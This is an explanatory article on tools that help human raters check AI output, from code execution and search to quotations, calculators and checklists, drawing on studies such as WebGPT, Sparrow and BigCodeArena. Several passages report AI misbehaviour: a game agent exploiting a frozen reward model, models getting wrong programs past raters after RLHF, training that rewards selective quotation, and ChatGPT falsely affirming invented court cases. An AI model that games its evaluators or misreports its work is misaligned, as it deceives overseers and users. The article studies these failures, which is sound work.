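# Verification tools for people who rate AI output: code execution, search, calculators and checklists

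## What does a rater do, and why is reading an answer often not enough?

A rater is a person who judges the output of an AI model by scoring an answer, marking it right or wrong, or choosing the better of two. Developers use these judgements to train and test models. Raters mostly work by reading, but reading is often not enough to tell whether a program, a calculation or a factual claim is right. Most verification tools let the rater check an answer against something outside it, for example by running code or looking up a source. A checklist helps by breaking the judgement into separate questions.

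Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a Python function that rounds prices to whole euros, with halves going up, and the model offers two programs. Program A uses `round(price)` and comes with a comment and a paragraph of explanation. Program B uses `math.floor(price + 0.5)` and has neither. The rater has to decide which one serves the shop owner better. Program A is wrong, although it looks like a direct translation of the request. Python's `round` sends an exact half to the nearest even number, so 3.50 becomes 4 but 2.50 becomes 2. Program B adds half a euro and drops the fraction, which gives 4 and 3, as the shop owner wanted. A rater who knows Python's rule will see the fault at once. Other raters may miss it even if they read Program A carefully, but running it on 2.50 would expose the error.

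Developers collect such judgements in several formats. A score, such as four out of five, is quick to give but hard to interpret, since nobody can tell from the number whether the rater checked the rounding or liked the comment. A verdict of "right" or "wrong" is easier to audit because researchers can compare it with a reference label, the verdict they treat as true, such as the result of a full test suite or a careful expert check. A comparison spares the rater from setting a standard, but the rater still picks a winner when both programs are wrong. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in which people judged longer pieces of generated text. They found no dominant format, with yes-or-no judgements in 26% of the papers, comparisons of two answers in 22%, scales with labelled steps in 22% and numeric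 scales in 21%.

### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce what raters approve of. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general scheme. People give feedback on a system's behaviour, and a separate model, the reward model, learns from it to predict their approval. The system then trains against these predictions, so people don't have to judge every attempt.

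When the feedback consists of comparisons, the usual method assigns each answer a number r and assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If three raters in four prefer Program A, the best fit puts its reward about 1.1 points above Program B's. Whether the rounding is correct affects the reward only through the raters' choices. Further training then makes answers like Program A more likely, with both the wrong function and the tidy comment. Raters' random mistakes matter less than a fault most of them miss, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, while the missed fault pushes the reward in the same direction every time.

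Leike and colleagues describe an example of this gap from Atari games. Researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new game-playing agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model went up while its real score in the game collapsed. The researchers could tell because an Atari game keeps its own score. Leike and colleagues recommend that people keep giving feedback during training so they can spot and correct such exploits. This only helps with exploits that people can see, and some models were better after RLHF at getting wrong programs past their raters.

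### Two ways to be wrong

A rater can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. The table gives an invented example of 100 answers, 70 of which are right according to the reference label.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The rater judged 63 + 18 = 81 answers correctly, an accuracy of 81%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as right: 12 of 30, or 40%. (It is easy to confuse this with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 12 of 75, or 16%.)

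Accuracy alone can make a careless rater look good. Someone who accepts every answer without reading it scores 70% on this set, with a false positive rate of 100%. If a better model wrote the answers and 95 of them were right, the same rater would score 95% and still catch no errors. The false positive rate matters especially for training, because the reward model learns to reward every error the rater accepts.

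### What sways a reader

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how many errors raters let through. Crowdworkers marked news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, while a separate group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it far less, so a single score can hide them. The crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors. Inter-rater agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is full agreement.

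In a further experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively. The researchers themselves then checked a sample of the answers for factual errors. Excluding refusals, the shares of answers with errors were as follows.

| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers found errors in | The researchers found errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
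| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 answers, about sixty in each of five writing styles, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' and researchers' error rates is much too large to be chance, at least for ordinary and assertive answers. Cautious answers probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

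These crowdworkers also had a tool, as their instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Their pay suggests why this instruction helped so little. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, at a median of just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes to read both answers, look for seven kinds of error in each and do any searching. Hosking and colleagues did not record who searched, so their figures cannot separate raters who searched and missed the error from raters who never searched.

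Assertive answers also earned higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), so RLHF may train models to sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues had evidence from only one RLHF-trained model, Llama 2 13B, which sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary because the models differed in other ways. They also cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues, which found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, which Kabir and colleagues attribute partly to their wordy, chatty style.

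All of these models were far weaker than those of late 2026, and the error rates would be different today. Raters still need to check answers, though. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the factual questions it failed to answer correctly, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report on new models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For the rest, it admitted that it did not know or gave a partly correct answer. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is only 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

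More recent work is consistent with Hosking and colleagues' findings. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) treated dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible. A rater's doubts may not help much either. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people rated the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies, and said how confident they were. The presence of a fallacy affected their confidence much less than it affected their ratings of the logic. A rater who uses a tool only when unsure will therefore leave some errors unchecked.

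### Critiques and tools

A model can help a rater by writing a critique, a set of comments on an answer's flaws. A critique of Program A might include the comment "This function rounds some halves down," a claim the rater has to believe or check. If the rater runs the program on 2.50, it returns 2, an observation that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty or skill in argument. But the rater will recognize 2 as wrong only after working out that the shop owner wanted 3.

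The distinction is less clear when a model chooses what the rater observes. Suppose an assistant demonstrates Program A on 2.40 and 3.50, and the program prints 2 and 4. Both outputs are genuine and correct, but the rater accepts a program that fails on 2.50. By choosing the inputs, the assistant implied that these two prices were enough. Search has the same weakness, since a model can quote a source word for word and leave out the sentence that follows. A model's choice of input can also help the rater. If a critique ends with "try 2.50", the rater can confirm the failure in a few seconds and no longer has to trust the model that wrote it. So it matters whether raters can pick their own inputs and searches or see only what a model has picked.

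Raters can misuse any help from a model in two ways. Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong, and so judging worse than they would alone. Under-reliance means failing to use its help when it is right. Suppose a rater working alone judges 70 of 100 answers correctly and an assistant judges 80 correctly. The rater's 70 include 58 that the assistant also gets right and 12 that it gets wrong. Copying the assistant every time raises the rater's score to 80 but loses those 12. Ignoring it keeps the 12 but misses the 22 that only the assistant gets right. A rater who always knew when to trust the assistant would score 92. The rise from 70 to 80 alone does not show how much of the remaining gap comes from over-reliance. To measure that, researchers need to separate the cases in which the assistant was right from those in which it was wrong.

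The idea of helping the evaluator in this way goes back at least to a 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind. Their approach assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They compare this with a computer science problem, finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a route can take exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed one is quick. But checking it means following the route from point to point, not just reading the list and finding it plausible. Leike and colleagues also accept that some results are too technical or too large for a person to judge unaided, and their examples include machine code and a corporate network.

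For such cases, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling. Developers first train an agent on a task that people can judge alone. That agent then helps people judge the work of a more capable agent, which in turn helps with the next. The kinds of help they list include supplying relevant information, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting the inner workings of the agent being evaluated, and solving sub-problems the person has split off. To judge a novel, for example, a person might get a plot summary, a spelling check and notes on how the characters develop. Running a program on an input the rater chooses fits this description as well as a written critique does.

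The paper was a research plan and did not test the recursion. It also warned that if the evaluation leaves out one aspect of the task, the new agent may optimise that aspect in an undesirable direction. This risk applies to every tool and checklist. As a remedy, the paper suggested having one agent propose how to divide up the evaluation and another look for what the division omits. It left open whether one assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the next.

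It is hard to find out how much help raters usually get. In the survey by Mei and colleagues, only about half of the papers included the guidelines that raters worked from. 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, such as a training period or a pilot study, and 29% gave details of payment. The most common number of raters was three. These figures count only what was reported, so some teams may have trained their raters well without mentioning it. The survey also leaves out code generation, where running the answer is the obvious check. Mei and colleagues answered 37 questions about each paper, but none covered whether the raters could search, calculate or run anything.

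## Which tools have raters been given, and what can each settle?

Raters have used six main kinds of tool, which let them run a program, write or approve tests for it, search for sources, read quotations that someone else has picked, redo calculations, or work through a checklist. Each tool checks something narrower than whether the answer is right, and the rater has to judge the rest without it.

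| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What the rater needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | What a program does on one input | What it does on other inputs, and what it ought to do | A sense of which inputs may cause trouble, and of the right output |
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected result on every tested input | Untested inputs, and whether the expected results are right | The ability to turn a request into exact expectations, and usually to read code |
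| Search | What other sources report about a claim | Whether those sources are reliable, and whether better ones exist | Good search terms and enough knowledge to weigh the results |
| Quoted sources | Whether a passage backs a claim | Whether the passage is true, and what its context or other sources would add | Careful reading |
| Calculator | Whether the arithmetic is right | Whether it is the right calculation | The ability to set up the problem |
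| Checklist | The rater's verdict on each listed point | Unlisted faults, and whether each verdict is right | An understanding of each question, and often another tool to answer it |

Even a simple program can raise a question that running it won't settle. Program B, which rounded the shop owner's prices correctly, rounds a refund of −2.50 to −2. That is rounding up on the number line, as requested, but a shop owner who thinks of the refund as 2.50 euros to hand back may have wanted 3. Running the program shows the −2, and the rater has to decide whether it is a fault. A unit test records the decision, for example by running the program on −2.50 and comparing the result with −3. The test can then check a thousand other programs without further work from the rater, but if the rater guessed the shop owner's wishes wrongly, it will reject every correct one.

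A checklist gives raters no outside information. The question "Does the program round halves correctly?" may remind a rater to try 2.50, but a rater who only reads the code can still tick "yes" for Program A.

### Right arithmetic, wrong answer

Suppose the shop owner asks a model for the pre-tax price of a jacket that costs 120 euros, including 20% tax. The model answers as follows.

- 20% of 120 is 24.
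- 120 − 24 = 96.
- The price without tax is 96 euros.

A rater with a calculator can confirm both calculations, but the answer is wrong because the model took 20% of the price after tax, when the tax is 20% of the price before tax. If the price before tax is p, then p + 0.20p = 120, so p = 120 / 1.20 = 100 euros.

The rater can find the error with the same calculator by entering a different calculation. Adding 20% to 96 gives 115.20, not 120. This tests the answer against the original problem instead of repeating the model's steps. It takes one multiplication, but the rater has to know what the tax is a percentage of. Software can recheck the model's steps without a person, so a rater with a calculator is most useful when they set up the problem themselves.

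### The model's own tools in human hands

While developing LaMDA, a dialogue model, Google gave crowdworkers a calculator, a translator and a search system behind a single text box (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, *LaMDA*, 2022). A crowdworker who typed "135+7721" got 7856, and one who asked for Rafael Nadal's age got 35. The model later used the tools in the same way, so it could learn by imitating the crowdworkers' queries.

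Crowdworkers read the model's statements one by one and decided whether each contained a claim that needed checking. They did not check common knowledge or harmless inventions about the character the model was playing. They researched the remaining claims with the toolset and could then rewrite the statement, adding the web addresses of their sources. Google collected about 40,000 turns of conversation for this purpose.

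Such research can catch unsupported claims that sound reasonable, like one in a LaMDA draft. The model wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. After two searches turned up nothing to support the claim, the model replaced it with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's Japanese flower arranging.

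The crowdworkers who graded the model's answers had a different task. Three of them judged each of 784 responses, and the majority verdict counted. They were instructed to verify every factual claim with a search tool and to answer "No" if any information contradicted the general consensus in the results. The instructions do not mention the calculator or the translator. So although LaMDA is an early case of people using a calculator to correct a model, it offers no evidence on whether calculators make ratings more accurate.

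Thoppilan and colleagues compared people with and without search, but these people were writing replies rather than rating them. Crowdworkers made well-supported claims more often when they could search. LaMDA's replies contained more sourced information than replies by people without search, but much less than replies by people with it. The crowdworkers may have set a low standard, since they had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies.

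### Quotations instead of research

OpenAI had taken a different approach a month earlier with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web and saved passages for its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, did not require raters to do their own research, which they expected to be difficult and subjective. Raters judged whether each claim was common knowledge or had the backing of a reliable passage. They compared two answers to the same question in seven steps:

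1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not get an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its passages.
3. Rate how trustworthy the passages are.
4. Mark how well supported and how relevant each claim is.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported claims, irrelevant material, usefulness and coherence.
7. Give an overall verdict, from "A much better" to "B much better".

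OpenAI's 56 contractors took about ten minutes on average per comparison, while Hosking and colleagues paid their crowdworkers, who had to find their own evidence, for less than three. Most of the contractors had a university degree, and they were paid by the hour and had passed a paid trial. Even so, two contractors given the same passages and procedure agreed on only 73% of comparisons, counting half a point when only one rater called a tie. Raters choosing at random would agree slightly more than half the time.

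For most of the project, the contractors had to complete every step of the procedure in only a tenth of the tasks. In the rest, only the final verdict was required. Training used only that verdict, so one based on a careful check of each claim counted the same as one based on a quick impression.

For one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues removed the references and gave a new group of raters a search engine instead. This group preferred WebGPT's answers to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Raters who had the references preferred WebGPT's answers to ones by human writers using the same browser 56% of the time. The two groups compared WebGPT with different competitors, so the figures do not show which tool worked better. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with human writers more meaningful, partly because judging facts without references often takes expertise, even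 with a search engine.

DeepMind simplified the rater's job further with GopherCite, which attached a single quotation to each answer. Software forced the model to copy the quotation exactly from a retrieved page, so raters did not have to check that it was genuine. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, had raters ask two questions about each answer before choosing the better of two:

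- Is it plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question?
- Is it supported, meaning that the quotation is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true?

The two questions reveal different faults. When GopherCite was asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit with seeds there. The quotation supported this, but the reply explained nothing, so raters marked it supported but implausible. When the model was asked for the date of an event in a poem, it gave an exact day in 1977 and quoted lines that contained no date. Raters marked the answer plausible but unsupported.

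Menick and colleagues used training data only from raters who agreed with the researchers' preferences on at least 85% of test cases. In the main evaluation, raters judged up to 80% of GopherCite's answers to 115 factual questions both plausible and supported, and up to 67% of its answers to 121 requests for explanations. GopherCite, like the other early systems here, was far weaker than the models of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to current answers.

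### When a quotation supports a false claim

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters who saw the quotations found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. In a separate task, raters saw the same answers without quotations, next to correct and incorrect answers from the benchmark, and judged only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers truthful. More than a third of GopherCite's answers must therefore have passed the quotation check without being judged truthful.

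When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and supplied a quotation about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted both answers as plausible and supported. Their comments suggest they knew the claims were not literally true, so clearer instructions might have helped.

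Better instructions would not remove a second problem, which comes from the requirement to support answers with quotations. Few people write that an energy drink does not make wings grow, so a model that gives the true answer may find nothing to quote, while a quotation supporting the false answer already exists. GopherCite could give a true answer and support it when someone had written an article debunking the myth, as with the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains.

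Ordinary factual claims can also be hard to check from quotations. A model may quote a study accurately but leave out several others that failed to replicate it, and a rater who sees only the quotation has no reason to object. Other true claims have no short quotation to support them. Showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, would require checking the occupations of every president.

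Training can make selective quotation worse. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Both teams suggested having models also look for evidence against a claim. A rater with a search engine could look for it too, but that would take up the time the quotations were meant to save.

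### Evidence together with rules

Later in 2022 DeepMind combined quotations with a kind of checklist. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow, a dialogue model that could show a passage of up to about 500 characters from a web page beside its reply. Raters first said whether the model should search the internet. They then judged whether each reply was plausible and, if it came with a passage, whether the passage supported it. Finally they picked the best reply.

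Raters said before reading each reply whether it would need evidence. In 7% of cases, they wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. After reading the reply, they decided about half the time that evidence would not have been useful. Some may have had good reason to change their minds, and others may simply have found the reply convincing. It is hard to distinguish these cases using the published figures.

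Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for a model's conduct, such as "Do not offer financial advice." In one task, a rater tried to make the model break a particular rule and then reported whether it had. In an experiment on the rules themselves, other raters judged finished conversations against at most five rules each, because people can keep only a handful in mind at once. The researchers combined the verdicts on specific harms into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any of the rules. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, was 0.53 on this combined verdict and 0.37 when raters answered one general question about harm. The experiment had no reference labels, so it shows that specific rules made raters agree more, but not whether the rules made their judgments more accurate.

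The final, general question about anything else that seemed wrong was still useful. When people tried to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that none of the specific rules covered.

Sparrow also shows how one tool, search, can work against another, a list of rules. Training did not reduce violations of the rule against medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected several causes, including a shortage of training data for that rule and the convincing web pages Sparrow often found to support medical answers. Many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have rewarded a well-supported answer without realising that the model should not have given it.

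When Sparrow gave evidence with a reply, raters judged the reply plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time. Glaese and colleagues point out that such replies can still be false, because raters did not have to check facts elsewhere. Some of the researchers therefore checked a small set of conversations against outside sources, and rated about 80% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true. Although the two percentages are close, neither can confirm the other, because they come from different conversations and measure different things.

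### Co-audit: help for the person who asked

*Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Microsoft researchers, covers tools for ordinary users. It defines a co-audit tool as any tool that helps a person double-check what a model has generated. Its main examples are two prototypes for spreadsheets, where a model writes code that many users cannot read.

The first prototype translates the code back into plain-language steps. A user who asks for average monthly sales might see that the program creates a new column and fills it with the sales column divided by 12. This is correct only if the sales column holds yearly totals. If it already holds monthly totals, the user can spot the mistake without knowing Python and edit the steps to correct it. A calculator would not reveal the mistake, because the division is right in either case.

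The second prototype, ColDeco, lets users inspect a calculation in parts. In one example, a program builds an abbreviation from a person's first, middle and last names. ColDeco can show the intermediate results as extra columns, each with a description in words. It also groups rows by how the program behaved on them, with rows that have an abbreviation in one group and rows where the program wrongly produced a missing value in another. A user can look at one row from each group instead of scrolling through the whole table, which partly solves the problem of choosing which inputs to examine.

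Gordon and colleagues also proposed design principles. One is to direct people's attention to the most likely errors, and they cited an experiment in which coloured highlights on uncertain figures helped users find incorrect information faster. Another is not to rely on a model to check itself. They described a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. It replied that they were, and a judge later fined the lawyer for submitting invented cases. They also warned that users might trust a checking tool too much, or ignore it if it took too much effort to use.

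The paper is a proposal and did not test whether co-audit tools improve people's judgement. The tools' intended users also know more about the task than paid raters usually do. The person who asked for average monthly sales knows what the column contains and what the figure is for, while a rater usually sees only the request and has to guess, as with the shop owner's refunds. Plain-language steps would show the rater how the program interpreted the request, but not whether that interpretation was correct.

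### What raters see now

Public information about raters' tools in 2025 and 2026 is patchy, and the survey by Mei and colleagues does not supply what is missing. Published instructions to raters, where they exist, give more detail. One example is the undated *Annotation Guidebook for Generative AI Data Labelling* from Climate Policy Radar, a non-profit that makes climate laws and policies searchable.

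Climate Policy Radar's raters see a user's query, the model's output, the source passages the model had when it wrote the output, and a list of questions to answer. DeepMind used a similar combination of evidence and separate questions for Sparrow. The passages all come from a single document, but raters aren't told which one, because Climate Policy Radar says it wants to assess only how well the model used the passages it had. Raters can check whether the output matches the passages, which suits that purpose, but they can't easily look up the rest of the document, where an exception to a quoted rule might appear.

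## Does running a program help people judge it?

People who only read a program often cannot tell whether it will run. In *SCCGBench* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), two annotators read 100 pieces of model-written code that request data, such as weather forecasts, from web services. The annotators largely agreed with each other about which pieces could run successfully, but their verdicts matched an automatic check in only 55% of cases, which is barely better than chance (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.05). On narrower questions, such as whether the code contacted the right service, they matched the check almost perfectly. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the check, which only simulates the web services. Wang and colleagues sent the real services nine requests that had failed the check, and five got a successful reply.

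Choosing between programs by reading them is also unreliable. In the *XSearch* (2026) user study, experienced programmers who saw only the code picked the correct snippet from five options 66% of the time.

Many people therefore run the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted about 500 accounts in which scientists described how they had checked a model's code. In 53% of the accounts they ran the code and looked for errors, in 19% they read it, and in 3% they used a test suite. Program A, which rounded the shop owner's 2.50 down to 2, runs without an error message, so anyone who checked only for error messages would accept it. It is harder to say how much running a program improves a rater's verdict, because researchers have rarely compared raters who could run programs with raters who could not.

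### How a platform runs untrusted code

Model-written code may delete files, run forever or send private data elsewhere, so raters should not try it on their own computers. Rating platforms run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they discard afterwards. BigCodeArena, a public website where people compare programs by two models, is a well-documented example. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, describe roughly these steps:

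1. A user types a request, and two models write a program each. The site hides the models' names.
2. Software extracts the code from each reply and uses its language label to choose one of eight environments, such as a web page, a game or a plain interpreter.
3. The site opens a fresh sandbox for each program and installs any outside libraries that the program imports.
4. Each program runs in its own sandbox, with limits on time and memory so that an endless loop cannot block the site.
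5. The user sees both results side by side. A result may be a working web page, a picture, some text or an error message.
6. The user can click and type in the running program, edit its code and run it again.
7. The user votes for A, B, a tie or "both bad", and then learns which models wrote the programs.

The company E2B supplies BigCodeArena's sandboxes and also supplied them to an earlier site, WebDev Arena. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine that starts in about 150 milliseconds, according to *How Arena Collaborated with E2B to Build LLM Web Development Evals* (Tizkova, 2025), an article on E2B's website. The isolation protects outside systems and stops one model's program from interfering with the other's.

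BigCodeArena shows neither result until both programs have finished. If one result appeared half a minute earlier, users might favour it even if the program was worse. The delay might come from a slow model or a long installation, neither of which reflects the quality of the code. However, users can't tell at first when one program really does run more slowly, although they may notice if they run both again.

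The sandbox also affects what the models write. BigCodeArena tells them to put everything in one file and to avoid web addresses that require an access key. Programs in languages such as Java and C++ must run without any input from the user and include their own example cases. The model therefore chooses the first inputs the rater sees, as the assistant did when it demonstrated Program A on 2.40 and 3.50. A rater who wants to try 2.50 has to edit the code, which takes some knowledge of the language.

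### What the votes on BigCodeArena can show

Over five months in 2025, BigCodeArena collected 14,123 conversations with ten models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All ten were far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Users were unpaid but got free access to the models, and 15 volunteers with programming experience also contributed. People wrote their own requests, so they usually knew what they wanted, unlike most paid raters.

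One user asked for an event planner and tested the first version by picking a date, entering a time and a video link, and checking that the form accepted a test event. The user then complained that the page looked boring, asked for emojis and brighter colours, and tried the new version with a fuller event description. A vote after such a session reflects both whether the program works and whether the user likes how it looks. BigCodeArena let users rate correctness, efficiency, maintainability and design separately, but these ratings were optional.

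Of 5,557 recorded sessions in which users clicked and typed in a running program, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Half a minute is enough for users to notice a blank page or a button that doesn't work, but they could easily miss a mistake in a tax calculation.

Zhuo and colleagues checked the votes by giving 470 sessions to two experts with more than five years of programming experience. The experts had up to ten minutes per comparison and had to run every program and interact with it carefully. One agreed with the original votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. An expert was about as likely to agree with an ordinary user as with the other expert. Many disagreements involved programs that both ran but handled inputs or error messages differently.

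These figures suggest that the votes reflect more than individual whims, but everyone involved could run the code. Zhuo and colleagues analysed 4,731 votes, keeping only those from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run. No group of voters judged the same programs from the code alone. The discarded votes would make a poor comparison, because people who don't run a program may have easier requests or care less about the result. BigCodeArena therefore cannot show how many votes execution changed, or whether it changed them for the better.

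### AI judges with and without the results

Zhuo and colleagues did make the direct comparison with AI judges, which are models that rate other models' answers. Fifteen models judged the programs from the 4,731 votes twice, once from the code alone and once when they also had the output, error messages and screenshots. They could choose A, B or a tie, and their accuracy was the share of verdicts that matched the human vote. Thirteen were more accurate with the results. The table shows accuracy without and with results for four judges.

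| AI judge | Diagrams | Games | Problem solving | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.7% → 69.8% | 57.3% → 65.4% | 43.8% → 57.5% | 54.6% → 63.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% → 71.8% | 58.1% → 66.2% | 52.0% → 57.9% | 56.7% → 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.4% → 76.5% | 58.8% → 68.8% | 52.2% → 63.1% | 58.7% → 66.2% |
| InternVL3-78B | 49.7% → 39.2% | 60.0% → 47.0% | 50.7% → 54.5% | 57.3% → 46.8% |

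Averaged over the thirteen judges that improved in Zhuo and colleagues' study, the results added about 14 percentage points for diagrams, 7 for problem solving and 5 for games. The diagram figure comes from only about 150 comparisons, but nearly all of the thirteen judges gained a lot on them. Zhuo and colleagues write that the gains were largest for diagrams and games and smaller for problem solving, but their figures support this only for diagrams.

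The kind of output a program produces probably explains much of this pattern. The code for a diagram lists boxes and arrows, so it is hard to tell whether the drawing will be legible, but a single picture shows the whole answer. The judges also got only one picture of each game, taken at the start, so they could not see whether the controls worked or the score went up. Programs that solve a problem mostly print text, which the judges could read in full.

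InternVL3-78B lost accuracy on diagrams and games but gained some on problem solving, where the execution results were mostly text. That suggests it had trouble with the screenshots, not with execution results in general. A smaller version showed a similar pattern. More evidence can evidently make a judge less accurate if the judge handles it badly.

These gains don't necessarily mean that execution makes people more accurate. The human voters had seen the programs run, so a judge given the results had more of the information they had and could predict their votes better, whether or not the votes were right. If voters preferred an attractive page with a broken calculation, a judge that made the same mistake would score higher than one that caught it.

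Newer AI judges have gained less. Chi, Hsu and colleagues (*Interaction-as-a-Judge*, 2026) had a model click through pairs of websites and gave judges the recordings. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with human votes from 65.6% to 69.1% but did not help GPT 5.6 Luna. They also tested judges on games with faults that people had confirmed. A judge recognised 71% of the broken features after playing the games, compared with 63% from the code alone.

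### A Run button or a live display

The closest thing to a controlled experiment with people is *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which compared two ways of running code. The researchers built LEAP, a Python editor with an AI assistant that suggests several programs for a task. Eight of the 17 participants used a version that continuously displayed the values computed at each line in boxes beside the code. The other nine had to press a Run button and saw only what the program printed. Most participants were students, and everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks.

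In one task, participants needed a program that finds the most common pair of neighbouring letters in a text and settles ties alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was fully correct. In "banana", "an" and "na" both occur twice, so the right answer is "an", but a program that keeps the last of the tied pairs returns "na". Someone who sees only "na" may well accept it, since no pair is more common. A live display would also show the counts (ba 1, an 2, na 2), which reveal the tie.

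The other task asked for statistics about a table of dogs, with missing values replaced by the average for dogs of the same size. Two of the five suggestions were correct, but they used Pandas, a library for working with tables that is hard to understand for people who don't know its commands.

Six attempts to check the suggestions failed, all in the Run-button group. In the letter-pair task, three people relied too much on the suggestions and accepted a program that handled ties wrongly. One of them never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the text they had been given and did not notice that two pairs were tied. One of these two had also trusted an incorrect comment in the code that the program settled ties alphabetically.

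In the dog task, three people ran out of time before they could tell which suggestions were right. Ferdowsi and colleagues count this as under-reliance. One person ran several suggestions but saw the output of only one, because they added no commands to print the results. Another, who had trusted the misleading comment, added a print command to every suggestion but had to change it and rerun the program each time, and lost track of which suggestions had looked promising. The third printed small parts of several programs, hoping to combine them, and did not finish.

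All eight people with the live display noticed the problem with ties. Five of them saw it in the intermediate values, and the other three found it by reading the code or trying their own inputs. Five people with only a Run button also found the problem, one of them by using intermediate values. In the dog task, people with the live display spent about 14% of their time in the panel of suggestions, compared with 30% in the other group. They also reported less effort and frustration.

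The difference in failures was not statistically significant. In each task, three of nine people failed with the Run button and none of eight failed with the live display. Of the 680 ways to pick three people out of 17, 84 take all three from the Run-button group and 56 take all three from the other group, so chance alone would produce a split this uneven with probability 140/680, or p = .206. Counting people who failed at least one task gives five of nine against none of eight, for which the same test gives p of about .03. But that count mixes two kinds of failure, and it is not reliable evidence if chosen after seeing the results.

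Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that people judge more accurately when execution takes less effort. The detailed accounts of the failures support this better than the numbers do. Everyone in the Run-button group could have printed the counts, and most of those who failed did run something, but they ran too little or could not keep track of what they saw. The suggestions came from 2023 assistants, which were far weaker than those of late 2026. Current models would probably handle the ties correctly, but people can still overlook an intermediate value or lose track of several similar programs. Raters who don't program would benefit less from a display of intermediate values than these participants did.

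No later controlled study appears to have compared raters who could run a program with raters who could only read it. Most have varied something else. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants judged short statements about what a function's result must satisfy. The experiment varied whether the statements were correct and how good the accompanying comments were, so it is relevant to the participant who believed a false comment, but it did not test whether running the code helps.

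### What a running program hides

Suppose the shop owner asks for a page where customers can search for products. The program puts the customer's search text directly into a database command. A rater who types "jacket" sees jackets, just as they would on a safe page. But an attacker who types a fragment of database code might get a list of every customer's address. To find this flaw by running the program, the rater has to know the attack and try it.

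People are often bad at finding security flaws without help. In the security challenges in *Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (2024), median accuracy was 1.0 for participants with a specialised AI assistant and 0.33 for those without it. The study tested the assistant, not code execution, so it doesn't show how much the second group would have gained from trying out attacks.

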